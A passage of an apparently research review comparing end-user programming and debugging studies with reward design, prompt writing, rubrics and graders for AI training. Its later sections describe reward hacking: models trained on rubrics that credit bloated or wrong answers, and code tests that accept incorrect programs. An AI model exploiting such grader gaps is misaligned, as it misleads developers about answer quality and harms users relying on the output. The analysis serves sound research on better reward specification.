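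The figure of one half comes from only ten Alice developers, whom Ko and Myers report studying in *Asking and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Program Behavior*. The eightfold saving in debugging time with their tool also rests on little data, because they compared five people who had the tool with four from an earlier study who did not.

Beginners get stuck at two different points when they debug. *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems* (Ko, Myers and Aung, 2004) classifies the problems of students learning Visual Basic.NET. According to Ko's *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, there were more than thirty students, and teaching assistants wrote down each problem that a student could not solve alone. Four of the six barriers concern writing a program, such as finding the right command or getting two parts to exchange data. The other two concern debugging.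 At an *understanding* barrier, the student cannot think of what might have caused the program's behaviour. At an *information* barrier, the student has a possible explanation but cannot get the evidence to check it.

Many people skip both steps. End users often care more about their task than about the program, so they change the code until it appears to work. Ko and colleagues note that this often adds further errors.

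### Clicking without thinking

Trying things out can help if people stop to look at the result. In *Tinkering and Gender in End-User Programmers' Debugging*, Beckwith, Kissinger and colleagues gave 76 people two spreadsheets with five planted faults each and just under an hour to fix them. Participants could mark a value as right or wrong, and the software then coloured the cells to show what they had tested and where a fault was likely. On average, they fixed about six of the ten faults.

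Beckwith and colleagues counted an action as *tinkering* when someone turned a feature on and immediately turned it off again. In one version of the software, marking a value took one click. The other version required more clicks but gave participants longer explanations and a choice of more tentative marks. Men tinkered an average of 27 times in the one-click version and 10 times in the other, while women averaged 14 and 12 times.

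The extra tinkering did not help the men. Nearly 17% of the tinkering by men with the one-click version was repeating the same action on the same cell, which gave them no new information. The more these men repeated themselves, the less well they understood the feature. One of these men fixed none of the ten faults. Among women, tinkering was associated with better understanding and more thorough testing.

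Among both men and women, those who more often paused for at least three seconds after an action fixed more faults, although the number of pauses explained only 7% of the variation. These are correlations, so careful people may simply pause more and fix more faults.

The study also found that people who began with more confidence in their ability to debug tested more of the spreadsheet, which complicates the prediction that overconfidence reduces testing. But this was confidence in a skill, which encourages people to persist. Panko asked students how likely their finished work was to be right, and someone who is sure of their ability to find faults can still suspect that some remain.

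### Few tests, small changes and failed repairs

If reward designers debug the way end users do, they will test few versions, change individual numbers without reconsidering what the reward measures, and often break one behaviour while fixing another.

The practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty tried an average of only 4.1 reward functions each, which fits the first part. The study offers little evidence on the second part because the notebook let them change only four numbers in the reward. The third part has the strongest evidence from programming, but nobody has counted how often it happens with rewards.

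Researchers could make such a count in Hungry-Thirsty by saving every version of the reward that a designer tries and computing its optimal policy for all 12 placements of food and water. They could then check whether each fault in the final reward was already in the first version or appeared during a repair. The prediction would succeed if designers introduced about half of the faults while repairing others, as in Alice, and fail if nearly all the faults were there from the start.

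### Hours of training for one answer

Ellen could run her game again within seconds, but a reward designer has to train a new agent to see the effect of a change. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports how long it took to run 11 faulty programs posted on Stack Overflow. Most of them trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, a standard beginners' exercise. The running times ranged from 3 seconds to almost ten hours, with a median of a little over two minutes.

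One training run with each reward is rarely enough to tell whether a repair worked. Training involves random choices, so the same reward can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in the next. Suppose a faulty reward produces a good agent in 60% of runs and a repaired one does so in 80%. A designer who trains one agent with each will see the repaired reward do better only 32% of the time. In 56% of cases both agents will be good or both will be bad, and in 12% the repair will seem to have made things worse.

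The designer would need about 80 runs of each version to detect this difference reliably. That would take six hours if each run takes two and a quarter minutes, but about nine weeks if each takes ten hours, unless the designer can do many runs at once. People who cannot do that many runs have to judge a repair on weak evidence, so it would be unfair to blame their habits for every fault they miss.

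A learning agent also lacks the kind of record that helped Ellen. Her tool traced the program's history back to the condition that had prevented Pac-Man from shrinking. In Alice, 68% of the questions people asked were about why something had not happened. A reward designer may well ask why the agent did not go to the food, but no single line of code stopped it. The agent's behaviour comes from thousands of training steps, and the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings affected each one.

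### One failure, three causes

An agent that takes a small treasure when a large one is nearby could have any of several faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test environment with this problem. The agent moves on a grid of 36 squares, where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1.

In a simplified version, a run lasts 12 steps, and the agent receives a treasure's points on every step that it stands on the treasure. The agent can reach the small treasure on its first step and the large one on its sixth. The designer intended a discount rate of 0.99. The table shows the return from each choice with no fault and with each of three faults.

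| What is wrong | Stay at the small treasure | Walk to the large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4 | 64.6 |
| Reward: large treasure worth only 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Algorithm: cuts every reward to at most 1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Setting: discount rate of 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.03 |

(Many learning programs limit rewards to a fixed range, which is called *reward clipping*. Here it makes the two treasures worth the same.)

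With any of the three faults, the agent goes to the small treasure and stays there. A designer who sees this might conclude that the reward for the large treasure is too small and raise it. This works if the reward was at fault, and 2 points are enough. If the algorithm clips rewards, no value will work, and the designer may spend days trying larger ones.

The most misleading case is the low discount rate, because the designer can appear to fix it by changing a reward that was never wrong. Raising the large treasure to 500 points gets the agent to walk to it in one layout. But if the treasure is one step farther away, the agent's return from it falls from 1.7 to 0.5, and the agent goes back to the small one.

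In a world this small, the designer can tell the causes apart by arithmetic, without any training. They calculate the returns of the wanted behaviour and the actual behaviour, using the reward and discount rate they gave the agent. If the wanted behaviour has the higher return, the reward is not at fault, and the algorithm has failed to find the better policy. If it has the lower return, the designer can repeat the calculation with a discount rate of 0.99. If the wanted behaviour now has the higher return, the original discount rate was at fault. Otherwise, the reward was. Most practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty never mentioned this calculation. It is harder for a walking robot, because the designer may be unable to produce an example of the wanted behaviour.

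### Fifteen practitioners and five planted faults

Even people who work with reinforcement learning identify few faults by reading code. Bouchoucha and colleagues planted five faults in a program for balancing a pole, marked where they were in the code, and asked 15 practitioners with a median of two years' experience to diagnose them. In 15 minutes, the participants identified an average of 0.87 faults, and six identified none.

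The participants then had another ten minutes with RLExplorer, a tool that monitors training and displays warnings with possible causes. They found 3.13 more faults on average, and by the end seven of the 15 had found all five.

This comparison is biased in the tool's favor. Everyone worked without the tool first, so they already knew the program when they started using the tool, and they would probably have found some of the remaining faults with ten more minutes and no tool. Bouchoucha and colleagues also took the planted faults from Stack Overflow posts, and they had designed many of the tool's checks around a list of faults from the same site.

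None of the five faults was in the reward. Two were in the starting values of the neural network, two were in how the program used a second copy of the network, and one was in how quickly the agent stopped exploring. So the study measures how hard it is to debug the rest of the system, where a designer has to rule out faults before blaming the reward. If practitioners find fewer than one fault in five even with the locations marked, a designer who changes the reward first may be doing so only because it is the easiest part to change.

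A tool like this could also mislead a designer. RLExplorer warns when an agent repeats the same action more than ten times, so it would probably flag an agent in Hungry-Thirsty that stays at the water and keeps drinking. Bouchoucha and colleagues list too little exploration among the likely causes of such repetition. But with P25's reward and distant food, drinking forever is the best policy, so more exploration would only lead the agent to it sooner. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that one symptom can have several causes and that the tool's suggestions may be wrong.

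### Do explanations help anyone repair an agent?

Researchers have developed many ways to explain a trained agent's behavior. One marks the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, another picks out short video clips of important moments, and a third splits the expected reward into its components. People usually judge these methods by asking users whether they feel they understand the agent, or by testing whether users can predict its next action.

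Rachum and colleagues propose to measure whether explanations help someone repair a broken agent. They had not yet run this benchmark when they published the design, so it has no results. In the plan, a language model that writes code receives a faulty agent and one explanation method. It can use the method as often as it likes within a budget, change the program and retrain the agent. The score is the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

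score = (repaired − broken) / (working − broken)

If the broken agent earns 20 points, a working one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 60, the score is 0.5 because the repair recovers half of the lost points. Rachum and colleagues will compare each explanation method with two controls, one in which the model gets none and one in which they tell it what the fault is. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method because results vary so much by chance.

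They expect at least one method to make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. RLExplorer's warning about repeated actions would be an example. They also cite research on auditing language models in which tools that did well in isolation often failed to help an AI investigator.

There is some evidence that explanations help people notice faults. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Olson and co-workers with an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. When non-experts were shown how the screen would have to differ for the agent to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. But they only had to recognise the flaw, which programmers already do fairly well. Interactive tools have had more mixed results. In one study, people who could question an agent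 made worse first guesses than people who watched a fixed set of clips, and did better only after checking their guesses.

The proposed score has a weakness when applied to rewards because it measures performance without checking whether the model identified the fault. A model that raised the large treasure to 500 points could get full marks if the test layouts were like the training ones. Rachum and colleagues avoid asking for the cause because they expect judgments of such answers to be subjective. Testing repaired agents in new layouts would catch at least some of these false repairs.

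### One reward for every yard, or one for each

Even a designer who knows that the reward function is faulty may fix it for one situation and break it for another. Suppose a delivery robot operates in two yards, losing 1 point for each square of pavement it crosses and more for each square of grass.

| Yard | Short route | Long route | Route the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 squares of grass | 9 squares of pavement | Pavement |
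| B | 2 squares of grass | 12 squares of pavement | Grass |

With a penalty of 2 for grass, the robot takes the short route in both yards, which is wrong in yard A. If the designer raises the penalty to 8, the robot takes the long route in both, which is wrong in yard B. Only a penalty between 3 and 6 works in both yards. Finding it is easy with one penalty and two yards, but much harder with five kinds of terrain and five yards.

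Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and had software combine them. Each participant used both this method and the usual one, in which people look for one reward that works in all the environments. In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for a robot crossing five grids with different terrain. In the second, 60 people set four numbers for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table.

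Ratner and colleagues measured time and *regret*, which is how much true reward a robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour. They calculated regret in environments the participants had not seen. They then ran three more experiments with the grids.

| Experiments | Participants | Time saved by separate design | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main studies | 90 | 51.4% | 69.8% |
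| Three follow-up experiments | 240 | 25.7% | 43.6% |

The smaller figures are probably a better guide to what a designer can expect. For the main grid study, the researchers chose environments that each contained only some of the terrain types, which suits separate design. In the follow-ups, they varied the conditions and included some in which they expected little benefit. The two methods did about equally well when every grid contained all five terrain types, because each separate reward was then as hard to write as a joint one. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

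The combination step uses the same formula as inverse reward design, but the software multiplies the evidence from all *N* environments:

P(*w\** | all the rewards) ∝ P(*w\**) × P(*w̃*₁ | *w\**, *M*₁) × … × P(*w̃*ₙ | *w\**, *M*ₙ)

Here *w\** is the true reward, and *w̃*₁ is the reward that the designer wrote for environment *M*₁.

Suppose the true penalty for grass is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8, the designer can write only these three numbers, and the reliability β is 1. The designer writes 8 for yard A and 2 for yard B. Each number gives the right route in its own yard, but the two numbers contradict each other.

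| True penalty | Chance of writing 8 in yard A | Chance of writing 2 in yard B | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 50% | 8% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 50% | 1.8% | 3% |

The software assigns an 88% probability to a penalty of 4, a number the designer never wrote. If the true penalty were 2, the designer would be unlikely to choose a reward that sent the robot the long way round yard A, and if it were 8, they would be unlikely to choose one that sent it across the grass in yard B. The robot then plans with the average of the possible rewards, a penalty of about 3.96, and takes the right route in both yards.

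Some of the benefit might have come from this calculation rather than from working on one environment at a time. Ratner and colleagues tested this by applying a similar calculation to the joint rewards. That reduced the regret of the joint rewards, but separate design still did significantly better.

The experiments support the prediction about failed repairs only indirectly. Participants took longer to design a reward when fewer rewards worked in all the environments, as one would expect if fixing the reward for one environment kept breaking it for another, but the researchers did not report how often this happened. Participants could see the robot's new route after each change without training an agent. So finding one reward for several environments is slow even when people can test changes quickly and don't have to wonder whether the algorithm is at fault.

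Separate design offers less protection against systematic mistakes. The formula treats each reward as independent evidence, but a person who scores states in one environment will probably do the same in the next. In the example of Alice and the grass, one reward made the robot 88% sure of what she wanted. Five would make it more than 99.99% sure, even if she had made the same mistake five times. Participants in Ratner and colleagues' study had little opportunity to repeat a mistake, because the researchers showed them the correct route and they could adjust the sliders until the robot followed it.

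## Do the patterns hold for prompts, rubrics and graders?

Most people who tell an AI system what to do now write sentences instead of numbers. They write a *prompt*, the text a language model reads before it answers. Developers also train language models using written standards, either a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, or a set of tests for a computer program. A *grader*, which may be ordinary software or another language model, applies the standard and turns each answer into a reward.

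The predictions from programming research assume a machine that can't work out what its user meant. Language models often can, so some of the predicted mistakes may matter less.

### From a list of criteria to a number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The grader decides whether each criterion is true of the answer. Ignoring the minus signs, the reward is

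(weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and dry the jumper flat. Answer B says to test the stain remover on a hidden patch, blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and put the jumper in a hot tumble dryer.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
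|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says to use cold water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to test a hidden patch first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends bleach | −3 | 3 (avoided) | 3 (avoided) |
| Reward | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/12 = 1 |

Answer B would ruin the jumper but gets full marks, because whoever wrote the rubric didn't think of the dryer. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The model would learn to answer more like B. The rubric would also give an empty answer 0.25 for not recommending bleach.

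Designers also have to decide what happens when grading fails. *Writer-R1* (2026) trains models to write, and its software gives a reward of 0.4 in that case. A text that deserved 0.3 would get a higher reward if the grader couldn't score it, though this matters only if the model finds a way to make grading fail.

For code, the grader is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with the results a correct program should produce. A program that passes every test typically earns 1, and any other program earns 0. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can do what its users need and still have security flaws or be hard to understand.

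Scoring states, the main fault in Hungry-Thirsty, is less of a danger here. A rubric usually scores a finished answer once, so its author can judge the whole result without working out how rewards add up over time. The danger returns if a model earns rewards at each step of a long task.

### People writing prompts in 2023 and 2024

Early studies of prompt writing used much weaker models than today's but, unlike most later research, observed people at work. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that people without AI expertise tested prompts opportunistically, generalised too much from single cases and treated the model as a person. Some gave up on potentially good prompts after one failure, even though their software supported systematic testing. End-user programmers debug in much the same way.

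Not everyone thought of the model as a person. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who asked a language model for help with unfamiliar software. One believed it worked like a search engine, and another typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two people broke the task into steps in their prompts and got what they wanted. Listing steps is a mistake when someone states a goal for a planning robot, but it may have been good practice with the models of that time.

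Knowing some programming was not enough to write good prompts. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 beginners wrote and edited prompts for programming problems at their own level. They struggled even though software checked the results for them.

### Criteria that change during grading

In most studies of reward design, researchers tell participants what the agent should achieve. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, instead let nine practitioners decide what counted as a good result. The participants started with a prompt that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets, along with its output for 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks. The software suggested criteria, wrote the checks and asked participants to mark some outputs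 as good or bad.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call such changes *criteria drift*.

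Criteria drift makes missing cases harder to classify. Whoever wrote the jumper rubric may have forgotten a rule about dryers, or the rule may not occur to anyone until they read an answer that recommends a dryer. In the second case, a reminder to check for omissions would do little, but reading a few bad answers might help. It is also unclear whether the change from "all" to "most" was an improvement. The participants may have understood the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

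People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One of them did not want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check for the # character, which matched only the second person's intention.

### How much can a model fill in?

If models reliably infer what people leave out, the human-interpreter assumption is no longer a mistake. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of its task's requirements, and the researchers measured how often three models met the other half.

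In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, where they reached this level in 70.7% of cases. They reached it in 22.9% of cases for conditional requirements, such as that a travel adviser should warn people about the weather when it matters.

The assumption was often right about format but usually wrong about special cases, which novice programmers also tend to leave out. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's much more capable ones probably meet more of the unstated requirements. In this study, the reasoning model o3-mini already met about a fifth more of them than the weakest model did.

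Developers don't seem to rely on the model consistently. Some of the requirements came from real prompts that developers had published, and models met 65.2% of these without being told to. Developers were evidently writing many instructions for things the model would have done anyway. They may have trusted it too little, like the participant who expected a robot to need more detail than a person, or they may not have known what it did by default. Yang and colleagues did not study developers at work or ask them why they included these requirements.

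A human assistant who is unsure can also ask for clarification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites research in which follow-up exchanges helped coding agents resolve more software issues, but the agents had trouble detecting when their instructions were ambiguous.

Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. The drop was far larger for some requirements, including ones that didn't obviously conflict with the rest. A developer who adds a sentence to fix one failure may therefore cause another, as programmers often do when they repair code.

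### Better guesses can hide a gap

A model that usually does the right thing without being told can make an omission in its prompt harder to find. Suppose a developer writes a prompt for a travel adviser and leaves out the instruction to mention visas. One conversation in five is about a trip that needs a visa. The developer reads ten test conversations before release. If any of them lacks a necessary visa reminder, the developer notices and fixes the prompt completely.

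| How often the model mentions a needed visa unprompted | Conversations that fail | Chance that ten tests show no failure | Average failure rate after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 70% of the time | 6% | 54% | 3.2% |
| 99% of the time | 0.2% | 98% | 0.2% |

The model that mentions visas 70% of the time makes fewer mistakes than the one that never does, but the finished product is worse on average because the developer is much less likely to notice the gap. When a model is right 99% of the time, the developer rarely notices the gap, but it does little damage. With ten tests, the product is worst on average when the model fails in about one conversation in eleven. Inference therefore helps most when it is nearly perfect or when the developer tests far more than ten conversations.

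A model update can also cause a prompt's unstated requirements to be missed after testing. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never written this requirement down would probably not have been checking for it.

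### What rubrics leave out

Experts who write rubrics also seem to leave out cases. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used five language models to check the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. By majority vote, the models flagged 89.1% of the rubrics as lacking a criterion that the prompt implied.

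This figure may be much too high. The models often disagreed about which rubrics were at fault, and no physician checked their verdicts. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that planted faults in some expert-written rubrics, left others unchanged, and asked a model to name the fault, if any. The model recognised only 18% of the unchanged rubrics as fault-free, though some of those may have had real faults. The rubrics in HealthBench Professional also average only about two criteria each, so their writers may have chosen to cover just the most important points. But even half of 89.1% would be far above the one or two in 30 that would have counted against the missing-case prediction, although the 89.1% is a share of rubrics, not of people.

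Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or free of some fault. Software generated these rubrics, but the physician-written rubrics in the original HealthBench showed a similar tendency, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

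They then trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate grader. Three leading models compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

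The judges could recognise a worse answer, but their scores did not reflect this when they followed the rubric. So a grader that can infer what a good answer looks like won't necessarily make up for a gap in the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the rubrics removed the decline, so they show only a correlation between the missing criteria and the worse answers. Their judges were also language models, not doctors. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a milder version of the same imbalance. Training on expert rubrics improved style, phrasing and format most, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

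Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. Five experts simulated by a language model decided which criteria were essential, so the experts who wrote the rubrics might have disagreed.

A rubric's author can also read a request too literally. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on these words rewards beginners' vocabulary lists, although someone who wants to improve probably knows some Spanish already. A model trained on such a rubric would learn to ignore context it might otherwise use.

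### "At least one of" and "all of"

The prediction about everyday readings of "and" and "or" also applies to rubrics. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points lists three warning signs, and an answer mentions one.

| How the author writes the criterion | Points for one warning sign |
|---|---|
| "Mentions at least one of the following" | 6 |
| Three separate criteria worth 2 points each | 2 |
| "Mentions all of the following" | 0 |

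Dixit and Hosseini split such lists into separate criteria and had the same graders score the same answers again. Splitting the "at least one of" lists lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that contained them, and splitting the "all of" lists raised scores by 19. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. The experiment shows that the wording affects scores, but not that anyone chose it by mistake. As Dixit and Hosseini point out, the physicians may have meant exactly what they wrote.

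There is better evidence that graders misread these words. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that all three stronger models rejected. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted one, even though its instructions said to give credit only if an answer met every part. A designer can therefore use "and" correctly and still have the grader reward answers that meet only one of the requirements. The more accurate grader made about a seventh as many errors, but the different types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

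### Tests that check the method

Test suites have a fault similar to stating steps instead of outcomes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the reviewed tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests loaded a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

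Other tests were too wide. In one case, OpenAI found that the original programmers had fixed three problems together and tested all three, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI examined only tasks that its model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. But the 82 faulty tasks would be 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks even if all the others were sound.

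These faults look like the ones that programming research predicts, but they have a different cause. The programmers wrote the tests to check their own changes, and the benchmark's creators later used them to define success for everyone. This can go wrong even if nobody thinks in steps or forgets a case. If a prediction must get the cause right as well as the form, the audit does not support the prediction about steps.

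Tests can also accept wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 23 of 100 tasks from one recent benchmark would accept an incorrect solution, compared with 2 of 62 in another. In two tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work, so a program that ignored the reported problem earned the full reward. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that how often tests accept wrong programs depends heavily on how people build and check the tests.

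Adding tests can create the opposite fault. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some added tests exposed real errors in programs that a dataset had labelled correct. Others used inputs that the specification did not allow, so correct programs failed.

### How much harm does a faulty grader do?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether a language model learns to program less well when its rewards come from weak tests. Zhang trained copies of a small model on 250 simple Python tasks. Some copies earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and others from a stronger set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same.

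The weak tests rewarded many programs that the stronger set rejected. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Yet models trained on the stronger tests did only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Training seems to have rewarded some existing errors without teaching the model to seek out weak tests.

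Mahmoud and colleagues got a very different result with a weak grader for medical answers. Among the criteria that the grader newly credited the model with meeting, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the more accurate grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept rising.

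One likely reason for the difference is how many tasks a single trick works on. Each weak test suite accepted particular wrong programs for one task, and those programs didn't help on the next. A medical grader that accepts vague or partial answers can reward the same style of answer on thousands of questions. Zhang's models were also smaller and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models might still learn to exploit weak tests.

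A written rubric doesn't always lead to this kind of failure. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes rubrics for scoring rewritten search queries. The researchers used a rubric for training only after it had ranked good rewrites above ordinary ones and its scores had tracked human judgments of the search results. During training, the reward and the ratings from separate model judges rose together. Rewriting a search query is a much narrower task than giving medical advice, so an answer has fewer ways to go wrong while still meeting every criterion.

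## Which aids reduce specification mistakes?

Warning students how often others had failed made them more realistic about their spreadsheets, but the spreadsheets hardly improved. Programming tools that show people something specific about their own work have done better. Some of these tools have counterparts for rewards, and language models can now do much of the work of writing rewards.

### Cells that nobody has checked

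A spreadsheet shows a value in every cell, even when the formula behind it is wrong. The coloured cells in Beckwith and colleagues' debugging study come from a method called "What You See Is What You Test", which Ko and colleagues describe in more detail. Suppose a teacher builds a sheet of grades. Cells with formulas start with a red border, which turns bluer when the teacher ticks a value as correct. If a formula uses the exam mark for some students and the coursework mark for others, the border stays purple until the teacher has ticked a result of each kind. The teacher can therefore see that a case is untested without knowing any theory of testing.

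In *WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm*, Rothermel, Cook and colleagues (2000) found that people who used the method tested more effectively and were significantly less overconfident. But the method relies on users to judge which values to tick as correct. In the studies that Ko and colleagues review, end users misjudged 5% to 23% of values and were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

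Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* summarises the more interesting of about two dozen studies that the method's developers conducted on tools for end users. One extension of the method suggests values to test. In a study of 12 people, the six who had this feature did much better at modifying a spreadsheet, although they tried their own values first and used the feature only when they got stuck. Another extension lets people write *assertions*, such as a rule that a grade must lie between 0 and 100. People were significantly better at fixing faults when researchers had already added assertions to their spreadsheets. In a follow-up study, users also wrote assertions themselves.

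### Asking a program why

The Whyline, the tool that helped Ellen with her Pac-Man game, lets a programmer click on something in the program's output and ask why it did or didn't happen. Ko and Myers compared six cases in which a person with the tool and a person without it made the same error. Finding the causes took a total of 934 seconds without the tool and 120 with it. In one case, both people had tried to shrink Pac-Man to a size of zero, an instruction that Alice ignores. The person without the Whyline spent five and a half minutes moving code around before suspecting the resize command. The person with it asked why Pac-Man hadn't resized and had the answer in 38 seconds.

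The earlier study had only nine participants, so a later experiment is better evidence. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers gave 20 software engineering students two real faults in an unfamiliar program of 150,000 lines. Half the students used the Whyline and the rest used a conventional debugger, with 30 minutes for each fault.

| | With the Whyline | With a conventional debugger |
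|---|---|---|
| Solved the first task | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Solved the second task | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Whyline group was also about twice as fast on the first task. Neither group could edit the program, which may have held back people who normally debug by trying changes.

The tool often led people to the faulty code without helping them see what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers explain that it can trace what caused an output but has no information about what the program is meant to do.

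### Which of these would work for rewards?

Colouring the parts of a reward function that have run would not help much. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent that eats and drinks passes through all four combinations of hunger and thirst, so all four of P25's numbers would soon turn blue. The fault appeared only when the food was far away, and the reward function doesn't include distance. A more useful display would show the 12 placements of food and water, and colour each one after the designer had checked what the best policy does there. Designers who write a separate reward for each environment get a similar benefit, because they have to look at every environment. For a self-driving car, someone would first have to list the situations, and could forget some.

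"Why" questions are harder to transfer to reward design. A designer who asks why the agent didn't go to the food could get two returns as an answer, one for staying at the water and one for fetching food. But software can calculate the second only if it has an example of an agent fetching food.

Assertions transfer most directly to reward design. A designer may not know how many points to deduct for a crash but can still state that a parked car should score higher than one that crashes. Such statements also give the software some information about what the designer wants, which the Whyline lacked.

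### Four ways a drive can end

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, turns statements of this kind into a score. A person ranks several trajectories from best to worst. Software calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and discount rate, then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

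P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards, so the coefficient also runs from −1 to 1.

In the paper's example, a car gets a return of 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The fourth outcome is a drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, though most people would rather stay parked. The four outcomes make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

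The designer could now make the crash penalty larger and see what happens to the score:

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 (tied with staying parked) | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

A reward with a crash penalty of 100 gets a perfect score but still isn't safe. A drive with a 5% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a car would choose it over staying parked. The coefficient doesn't reflect this problem because nobody ranked such a drive.

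The choice of trajectories therefore matters a lot. The researchers recommend including behaviours that differ in kind, and they took theirs from agents they had partly trained with different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

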